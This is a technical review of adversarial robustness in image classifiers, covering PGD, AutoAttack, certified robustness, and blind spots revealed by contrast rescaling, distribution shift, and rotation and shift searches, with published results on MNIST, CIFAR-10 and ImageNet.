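# Blind Spots in Learned Classifiers That Standard Adversarial Attacks Miss

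## How standard adversarial attacks work and what they can miss

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples and can reach high accuracy on new test images, but they may still mislabel images that someone has altered on purpose. An adversarial example is an input built so that a classifier gives it a label other than the true one, which is the label human judges would give. Researchers usually test for such inputs with a standard attack, in which they take a test image, follow the classifier's gradient within a small region around it, and record whether the predicted label changes. A classifier can pass this test and still have blind spots, which this reference defines as failures or weaknesses that the standard attack does not reveal.

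Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label the classifier gives it. A neural network with parameters θ uses x to compute a score, called a logit, for each label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on x when the correct label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted label changes.

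Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output it. The exact minimum is hard to compute for a deep network, so they used a general-purpose optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried with every network they studied. For AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet dataset, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small for a person to notice.

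Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples built against one network could fool others. They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. A network with a different architecture trained on the same images got 26.2% of the examples wrong, and a network trained on a separate set of images got 5.9% wrong, compared with about 2% of unaltered digits. Enlarging the changes by roughly 40% on average raised these error rates to 98% and 43%. So the failures were not specific to one training run, and they concluded that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots". They used the phrase for the nearby adversarial examples that standard attacks now look for, while this report uses it more broadly.

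### Gradient search inside a ball

A standard attack needs a rule for which changes count as small. Let δ be the change, a list with one entry per pixel value. The ℓp norm of δ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ. For p = 2 this is Euclidean length, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓp ball with budget ε is the set of inputs within ℓp distance ε of the original. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale.

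Different norms allow quite different changes. An image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows every number to change by 8/255, which gives a total change of Euclidean length 1.74, well outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. That ℓ2 ball allows a single number to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

The best-known search inside such a ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. For an ℓ∞ ball, one step is

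$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, and its sign determines only whether to brighten or darken that pixel. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the ball B(x, ε). For ℓ∞, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the ball and may restart several times.

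Mądry and colleagues put the same search to work in training. Adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked versions of its own training inputs, aims to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters θ that keep this worst loss low on average over labelled images (x, y) drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates θ on the results. An ordinary classifier's boundary only has to separate data points, but this classifier's boundary has to separate the balls around them. This requires a more complicated boundary, and Mądry and colleagues found that small networks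 could fail to learn anything useful when trained this way.

Large enough networks did learn under adversarial training. On MNIST, an ordinary network scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% after a single gradient step with ε = 0.3, while an adversarially trained one scored 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% after 40 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell to 89.3% when PGD used 100 steps and 20 restarts, which is why the attack has to be stated. Adversarial training worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where the network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255.

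### Why gradient search normally outperforms random testing

A tester could skip the gradient and try random changes instead. A linear classifier shows why this works badly. Suppose it multiplies each of the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and decides between two digits by the sign of the total. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 per pixel raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then contributes 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 in the same direction, and the score moves by 784 × 0.003 ≈ 2.35. (The sum ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.)

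If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each pixel's change, the contributions have the same size but mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.003 × √784, or about 0.08. If an image has a score of 1, the gradient-sign attack needs to change each pixel by only 0.13 to reach the boundary. A random pattern that changes each pixel by the full 0.3 would reach it only if the resulting change in score were twelve standard deviations from the mean. The gap widens with image size, because the change in score from the gradient-sign attack grows with the number of pixels, while the typical change from a random pattern grows with the square root of that number.

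This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave largely linearly. In a linear model that told 3s from 7s, a gradient-sign change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The paper also tested defences for a neural network. Training with random changes of ±ε per pixel lowered the network's error rate on gradient-sign examples only from 89.4% to 86.2%, while training on gradient-sign examples lowered it to 17.9%.

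Deep networks also tolerate random noise much better than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, and the classifier still got 51% right even though the digits were hardly readable. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems and trained a network on each. For every image with a small adversarial change, they sampled 2,000 random changes, some up to ten times as large as the adversarial one. Even the largest random changes usually left the label unchanged.

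They also proved a version of this for a simple case. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a flat boundary runs midway between them, at distance a from each centre. In high dimensions nearly all points lie about a from the boundary, so a well-aimed change barely longer than a suffices. Take data spread evenly through the balls and a random change drawn from a ball of radius r. The chance of a wrong label is then at most

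$$\left(1-\left(\frac{a}{1+r}\right)^2\right)^{n/2}$$

For a = 0.05, r = 2.5 and a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels (n = 196,608), this is about two in a billion, even though the random change can be fifty times as long as the aimed one needs to be.

### AutoAttack, certificates and current practice

A poor choice of step size or loss in PGD makes a classifier look more robust than it is. So that users don't have to choose these settings, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since lowered the reported robustness of many published defences. Two of the four are forms of Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. One form maximises cross-entropy. The other targets nine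 wrong classes in turn, and its loss is a ratio of logit differences, so rescaling all the logits doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, also follows gradients but looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and uses the model's output scores to judge them, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

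A failed attack doesn't show that adversarial examples are absent, since a better search might find one. Showing that requires a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction is constant over a stated set of inputs. Szegedy and colleagues already had the basic idea. If a network stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most a factor L, and L is small, then small changes to the input can't have large effects on the output. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove a version of this for a classifier split into stages. If the final stage's prediction stays the same for every shift of its own input up to size ρ, and the earlier stages stretch distances by at most L, then the whole classifier's prediction stays the same for every input change up to size ρ/L.

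Robustness proofs based on a network's Lipschitz constant, L, can be uninformative when the bound on L is too loose. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each of AlexNet's eight main layers, and the product of these bounds is about 790,000, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. With such a loose bound, the proof can't rule out adversarial examples, but this doesn't show that they exist. When a tight certificate is available, it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests, a certificate guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and AutoAttack reduced the measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy is between those figures.

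Evaluations from 2026 still follow this pattern. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard. Papers on robust models almost always report accuracy on clean images and accuracy under a standardised attack such as AutoAttack, as Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, observes. He collected the 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed in its four tracks, with entries up to 2024:

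| Dataset and ball | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ track classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, but only 75.28% under attack, even though it was built for that test.

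Some papers test robustness less strictly than the leaderboard does. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and attacks only a quarter of the test images to save computing time, which by its own estimate raises the reported accuracies by about half a percent. Khan and colleagues use PGD and two other gradient attacks, but not AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that includes adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence with knowledge of how it works. AutoAttack covers other items on that list, such as using a diverse set of attacks, but it isn't adaptive because it runs the same way against every model.

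### Four choices that can hide a failure

Every standard attack fixes its starting inputs, the changes it allows, its search method and its test of success. This four-part division is specific to this reference and is not an established scheme, but it helps identify which part of an attack caused it to miss a given failure.

Standard attacks normally start from unmodified test images. PGD may begin at a random point near an image, but it never leaves the ball around that image, so its result doesn't show how the classifier behaves elsewhere in input space. If a digit dataset contained only dark, crisp handwriting, a classifier could withstand the attack around every image in it and still be vulnerable around the same digits in paler ink.

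An attack may only make changes inside the ball, which stands in for the much vaguer set of changes that a person would consider unimportant. Mądry and colleagues called for fuller notions of visual similarity. Rotating a digit by a few degrees can turn a background pixel into ink, a change of nearly 1, while the usual MNIST budget allows only 0.3. The ball's size and shape both matter. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at various ℓ2 budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places when the budget differed from RobustBench's. They also note that a model robust to faint changes across the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, which the leaderboard does not cover. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework that runs 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 by default, adds budgets in other norms for the same reason.

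The search can miss an adversarial example that lies inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated points with far higher loss could exist. Their evidence came from their own networks and does not extend to models with gradient masking, whose gradients don't help an attacker find the adversarial examples that exist. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% when Auto-PGD used a different loss.

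The test of success compares the new prediction with the original image's label, but nobody checks that the label still fits the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this about adversarial training, where a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces a human labeller. The rule is safe enough when the perturbation budget is tiny, but it fails in both directions when the budget is large. Mądry and colleagues remark that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey and so "fool" every classifier. Conversely, if an edit turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still predicts 3 is counted as correct.

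## Small contrast and brightness changes on adversarially trained digit classifiers

Lowering a digit's contrast slightly may move it outside the small neighborhoods around the original images that adversarial training and standard attacks cover. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested such digits in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, using an adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had released for a public attack challenge. They slightly lowered the contrast of each test digit, also brightened it in some runs, and then ran an ordinary gradient attack from the altered image. The network still classified about 98% of the altered digits correctly before the attack, but the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% on the original digits to as much as 99.95% on the altered ones.

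### Moving the starting point

Zhang and colleagues store pixel values on a scale from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, which puts mid-grey at 0. They turn a test image x into a new image

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

with α slightly below 1 and β either zero or slightly above it. Multiplying by α pulls every pixel towards mid-grey and so lowers the contrast, while adding β brightens the whole image. MNIST digits have white strokes on a black background. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the strongest change in the experiment, the strokes stay fully white and the background becomes a dark grey, 30% of the way from black to white. The digit is still easy to read.

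They then attack x′ with a method by Carlini and Wagner, which follows gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. It generally found smaller changes than PGD. To guard against gradient masking, they start it both from a noisy copy of the image and from a uniformly grey image. An attack succeeds if the label changes and no pixel changes by more than a set threshold. They measure the pixel changes from x′, not x, because they treat the rescaled digit as a new natural image.

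Zhang and colleagues require that people recognise the rescaled digit and that the network classifies it correctly, so the digit is not itself an error. They call it a "blind-spot" image because they believe it lies in a region with little training data. This reference uses the term more broadly. Measuring accuracy on rescaled digits would not reveal the problem, since accuracy stayed between 98.1% and 98.5% for all six rescalings, compared with 98.2% for the original digits.

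A standard attack misses this weakness because it starts from the original digit and cannot change any pixel by more than 0.3. When the attack starts from a rescaled digit instead, its changes add to those made by the rescaling. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the rescaling alone raises each background pixel by the full 0.3, and the attack can then raise it further. The final image can therefore lie well outside the ball in which Mądry and colleagues trained their network to be robust, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their result shows that the robustness figures for the original digits are little guide to robustness on digits that a person would treat as the same, but it doesn't refute those figures.

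### Success rates under two thresholds

A fixed perturbation limit is looser when contrast is low. Multiplying two images by α shrinks every difference between them by the same factor, so a 3 and a 5 lie closer together after rescaling, and a change of 0.3 per pixel covers more of the distance between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report success under a stricter threshold of αε, where ε is 0.3 for MNIST.

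The right threshold for comparing rescaled digits with the originals is αε. Suppose a classifier ignored contrast and brightness completely, so that f(αx + β) = f(x) for every image. If a change δ fools it on x, then αδ fools it on x′, because x′ + αδ = α(x + δ) + β. Its attack success rate would therefore be about the same on rescaled digits at αε as on the original digits at ε. The match is only approximate, because a dark grey pixel can be made darker, unlike a black one. A rate well above 9.7% at αε is therefore more than a side effect of lower contrast.

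| α | β | Accuracy before attack | Attack success at 0.3 | Attack success at 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

At α = 0.9 and β = 0, whether the network appears vulnerable depends almost entirely on the threshold. The attack success rate is 75.2% at a threshold of 0.3 but only 15.2% at 0.27, not far above the rate for the original digits. With the other five rescalings, the network is highly vulnerable at either threshold.

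The effect was similar but milder on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing. Zhang and colleagues trained a network of the same design on it with ε = 0.1, because a larger ε would have reduced accuracy too much. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.1% on the original images, but attack success rose from 6.4% to 55.95%, even at the stricter threshold of 0.09.

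Networks trained for certified robustness failed in the same way. Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network to minimise a provable bound on the worst loss inside each ball. Rescaling with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raised attack success on it from 2.15% to 80.7% at the stricter threshold, while accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks by Sinha and colleagues, who train against the worst data distribution close to the observed one. Sinha and colleagues measure changes by Euclidean length. The same rescaling raised attack success on their networks from 12.2% to 45.6% on MNIST and from 31.4% to 62.85% on Fashion-MNIST, again at the stricter threshold.

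These results are consistent with the proofs, because a certificate covers only the ball around one particular input, and these methods optimise their certificates on training images, which did not include rescaled digits. Certifying a whole range of brightness and contrast changes requires a different technique.

### Distance to the training data

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by distance. Adversarial training only covers the surroundings of the training images, so an image far from all of them gets no protection. They give the same reading to an earlier attack that started from images made by a generative model. Since Euclidean distance between pixel values is a poor guide to how similar two images are, they compare features instead. Let h(x) be the output of one of a network's later layers, which is a list of numbers that summarises the image. The distance from a test image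 x to the training set is

$$D(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{train}}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\lVert h(x) - h\big(x^{(i)}\big) \right\rVert_2$$

where x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᵏ⁾ are the k training images whose features are closest to those of x. They use k = 5, and values up to 1,000 gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

Unmodified test images with larger D tended to be more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues sorted the correctly classified images into bins by distance and attacked each bin. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose with distance, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most successful attacks were on the more distant images. The trend appeared whether h came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one, and also on a dataset of German traffic signs. The paper shows these results in bar charts and doesn't give a correlation coefficient.

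The difficulty of the images could also explain the trend. A photograph of a cat in an odd pose is probably both unlike the training images and hard to classify, and it may lie near the decision boundary only because it is hard to classify. Leaving out misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because images that the network only just gets right are still included.

Comparing whole datasets gives weaker evidence. The average distance to the training data, adjusted for the scale and number of features, was 0.40 for MNIST, 0.42 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.67 for CIFAR-10. Attack success was 9.7%, 6.4% and 37.9%, so MNIST was closer to its training data than Fashion-MNIST but more vulnerable. An estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, ranked the three datasets in order of attack success. But we can't conclude much from this comparison because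 it covers only three datasets, each attacked with a different budget.

The rescaled digits are the biggest problem for this explanation. If distance makes them vulnerable, D should be larger for them than for the originals. Zhang and colleagues plotted D for both, using α = 0.7 and β = 0, a setting at which 82.45% of attacks succeed even under the stricter threshold. The two histograms were so similar that the researchers concluded distance could not reliably detect the attack. This also removes much of the support for D as an explanation, since the rescaling barely changes D but makes most digits easy to attack. The rescaled digits may still be far from the training data in some sense that D doesn't capture, but the paper offers no measure of this.

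In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) later trained robust models on images from several domains and tested them on a domain absent from training. Both measured and certified robustness carried over to the new domain, but here too, visual similarity to the training data did not correlate well with how much robustness carried over. The study measured similarity with FID, a score that compares the feature statistics of two sets of images.

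### Brightness cutoffs in the first layer

A rival explanation looks at individual pixel values. It is easier to follow on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. On that scale, the rescaling turns a black pixel into 0.5 − 0.5α + β, and an attacker who may change each pixel by up to τ can then raise it to

$$b_{\max} = 0.5 - 0.5\alpha + \beta + \tau$$

The table below sorts all 13 MNIST success rates by this value. The rates come from Zhang and colleagues, but the calculation and ordering are original to this report.

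| Highest value the attacker can give a black pixel | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.40 | 93.65% and 94.85% |
| 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.45 | 98.60% |
| 0.50 | 99.55% |
| 0.51 | 99.95% |
| 0.60 | 99.95% |

The success rate never falls as b_max rises, and most of the increase comes between 0.32 and 0.40. The network's first layer suggests why. Mądry and colleagues inspected it and found that adversarial training had left only 3 of its 32 filters in use, each with a single non-zero weight. An ordinary filter combines neighbouring pixels, but a filter with one weight can only rescale the image and cut off everything below some brightness. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the approximate constants for the same network that Zhang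 and colleagues attacked. For a pixel of brightness u, the three filters compute

$$\max(0,\ 0.6(u-0.3)), \quad \max(0,\ 1.34(u-0.3)), \quad \max(0,\ 0.86(u-0.7))$$

An independent inspection in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) also found that the entire first layer only scales and thresholds the image.

On an original digit, nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, where all three filters still output zero, so brightening the background has almost no effect on the later layers. After rescaling, the same attacker can push background pixels past the cutoff. At a pixel value of 0.35, the two filters with a cutoff of 0.3 output about 7% of what they output for a white pixel, and at 0.51 they output 30%. The attacker can do this to hundreds of background pixels and choose the pattern.

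This account predicts some results that the size of the rescaling does not. Images with α = 0.9 and β = 0 are closer to the originals than images with α = 0.8 and β = 0, yet attacks succeed on 75.2% of the first set (at τ = 0.3) and only 52.3% of the second (at τ = 0.24). This is as we would expect if success depends on how bright the attacker can make the background, which is up to 0.35 in the first set and 0.34 in the second. Changes to the strokes can't explain the pattern. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, attacks succeed on 99.95% of images, even though the strokes stay fully white and an attacker with τ = 0.21 can darken them only to 0.79, compared with 0.7 on the original digits.

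If the cutoff is the cause, a slightly larger budget should also break the network on the original digits. Mądry and colleagues did find a sharp drop in accuracy just above ε = 0.3. So adversarial training seems to have moved the decision boundary just beyond the perturbation balls used in training, at least in the directions that brighten the background, and rescaling moves the starting image towards that boundary.

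Attacks in another norm can also cross the cutoff. Tramèr and Boneh trained a similar network, which kept 91.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3. They then allowed changes of Euclidean length 2, which can move some pixels by much more than 0.3. Accuracy was 78.1% against PGD but 14.0% against an attack that uses predicted labels instead of gradients. PGD did badly because a filter below its cutoff has a gradient of zero, so the attacker can't tell which black pixels to brighten. The grey starting image may have helped Zhang and colleagues because all its pixels are at 0.5, where the filters with a cutoff of 0.3 have nonzero gradients.

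The cutoffs may also explain why D barely moved. At α = 0.7 and β = 0, the background is at 0.15, still below 0.3, so the first layer of the adversarially trained network outputs zero for it, as it does for a black background. Features computed from that output would be largely unaffected by the change in the background.

Networks trained with a smaller budget should become vulnerable at a lower pixel value. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, trained with ε = 0.1, fits this prediction. Its attack success is 2.15% when black pixels can reach 0.10, 15.4% at 0.14, about 30% at 0.15 and 80.7% at 0.19. Attack success on the Fashion-MNIST network from Zhang and colleagues also rises with the pixel value, except for a small drop from 19.15% at 0.14 to 18.55% at 0.145. Zhang and colleagues did not inspect the first layers of these networks, so it is only a guess that they contain similar cutoffs.

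Cutoffs alone do not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of cutoff filters and either a model's performance or gradient masking. Cutoffs explain the MNIST results better than distance does, but they don't explain the CIFAR-10 trend, because CIFAR-10 pixel values spread across the whole range and no single cutoff separates background from object.

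### Robustness on other shifted test data

Zhang and colleagues accept that data augmentation, such as adding rescaled digits to the training set, may remove some blind spots, but they argue that no training set can cover all the valid variations of high-dimensional images. The retrained network may also be less robust than the original, even when each is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered whole datasets in ways that preserved their meaning, then trained and tested networks on the altered versions. They rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and trained with Wong and Kolter's method. The certified error, which is the share of test digits without a proof of correct classification, was 3.0% on the rounded digits and 37.7% on ordinary MNIST. This fits the cutoff account,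 since a cutoff works best when no pixel has an intermediate value.

Ding and colleagues also smoothed MNIST digits, which adds grey pixels around the strokes, and applied gamma correction to CIFAR-10, which changes brightness much as different lighting would. Models with ordinary training had similar clean accuracy across versions of each dataset, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models varied significantly.

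They give a simple case in which this must happen. Take images with d pixels, spread evenly over all possible pixel values. If the label depends on whether one particular pixel exceeds 1/2, a perfect classifier can be fooled on a share 2ε of images by changes of up to ε per pixel. If the label instead depends on whether the sum of all pixels exceeds d/2, a perfect classifier still makes no errors on clean images, but an attacker can fool it on a share of at least

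$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, these shares are 20% and about 97%. A reversible transformation of the images turns one problem into the other, so clean accuracy can stay perfect while robustness nearly disappears.

Research on larger datasets has mostly kept the model fixed and changed the test images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled 23 such shifts, along with six types of attack that the models had not been trained against. They found that robustness carries over poorly to shifted data, but that a model's robustness on ordinary test images predicts its robustness on shifted ones, with an almost perfect linear trend across 706 models.

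*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) shows how large the loss still is. It compares several ways of adversarially training a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Full training updates all 85 million parameters, LoRA trains small added components instead, and the paper's own method updates fewer than 5% of the original parameters. The table gives the paper's results, with robust accuracy measured after 20 steps of PGD.

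| Test set | Clean accuracy, full training | Robust accuracy, full training | Robust accuracy, LoRA | Robust accuracy, sparse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.58% | 44.41% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 72.80% | 25.05% | 27.10% | 28.20% |
| CINIC-10 (images from ImageNet) | 60.62% | 22.54% | 23.32% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-10-C (strong corruptions) | 69.58% | 25.21% | 26.79% | 27.86% |

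Lower clean accuracy accounts for only part of the drop. With full training, about 51% of the CIFAR-10 images that the model classifies correctly remain correct under attack, compared with 34% to 37% on the shifted sets. Full training is more robust than LoRA on CIFAR-10 but less robust on all three shifted sets. These gaps are only one or two percentage points, so the linear trend could still hold across hundreds of models, but it may not predict which of two similar models will be more robust on new data.

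The losses can be greater when the starting image belongs to none of the classes. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models were up to four times as successful when they started from images outside the dataset. Models without adversarial training were about equally vulnerable to both kinds of attack, so the difference reflects that adversarial training mainly protects against attacks that start near the training data.

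These results don't isolate the effect of more training data, collected or generated, so they don't show whether it would close the gap. If the linear trend holds, extra data that improves robustness on ordinary test images should also improve it on shifted ones, but robustness on the shifted images would still be lower. *OODRobustBench* concludes that doing better than the trend requires new approaches. In one medical application, Alhamoud and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples to the training data significantly improved how well robustness carried over, with little effect on clean accuracy.

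## Rotations and shifts that gradient search does not find

A slight rotation doesn't change what a photograph shows, but it usually changes the pixels far more than a standard attack allows. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) looked for adversarial examples made only by rotating and shifting images. When they tried a grid of 775 rotations and shifts on each CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 2.8%. A gradient search over the same rotations and shifts lowered it only to 62.7%. A tester who relied on gradient search to find harmful rotations and shifts would therefore miss most of these failures.

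### Three ways to choose a rotation and a shift

Fawzi and Frossard had already shown in 2015 that small rotations and shifts can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues asked how best to search for them. Their attacker chooses an angle φ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

$$\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{bmatrix}$$

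The new positions rarely fall on whole pixels, so the program blends the values of neighbouring pixels. This blending lets the attacker compute how the loss changes with φ, δu and δv and follow that gradient. The program fills any empty space with black. The angle may be up to 30° in either direction and each shift up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet.

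Engstrom and colleagues compared three attacks that each choose a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a rotation angle. Gradient search starts from a random setting of these three parameters and takes 200 PGD steps, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range. Worst-of-10 tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775 settings. Worst-of-10 and grid search need only the network's outputs. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each attack, with one random setting per image as a baseline.

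| Dataset | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as a single random rotation and shift. Trying ten random combinations lowered accuracy more than gradient search on all three datasets, with a small fraction of the computation.

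Random tries work well when many settings fool the network. If a share p of the allowed settings does so for a given image, the chance that at least one of k random tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a fraction p of settings fool the classifier on an image, ten random tries have an 89% chance of finding one when p = 20%, but only about a 10% chance when p = 1%. The grid's advantage is therefore greatest on images that few settings can fool. The CIFAR-10 results imply that p varies widely between images. A single random setting produces an error 39% of the time. If p were 39% for every image, accuracy after ten tries would be 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%, but the measured accuracy was 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues also found that few grid settings fooled the classifier on most images, but a significant minority of images were misclassified at 20% or more of the settings.

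The grid also misses some rotations and shifts, because its angles are 2° apart and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. Grid accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed combination of rotation and shift. The bound may be loose on ImageNet, where the gaps between shifts are large.

### Local maxima and scattered angles

To find out why the gradient helped so little, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images as a function of angle and horizontal shift. The plots had many local maxima, most of them low. A gradient search climbs to a nearby maximum and stays there, even if the loss is much higher a few degrees away. The MNIST plots had fewer maxima but contained large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow.

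In a test on 50 random images, the rotation angles that fooled the ImageNet networks were scattered, with gaps between them. A photograph might be misclassified at 6°, classified correctly at 12° and misclassified again at 20°. Rotating an image traces a curve through input space, and for such images the curve crosses the decision boundary several times. A tester who checks only the largest allowed rotation therefore can't assume that smaller ones are safe.

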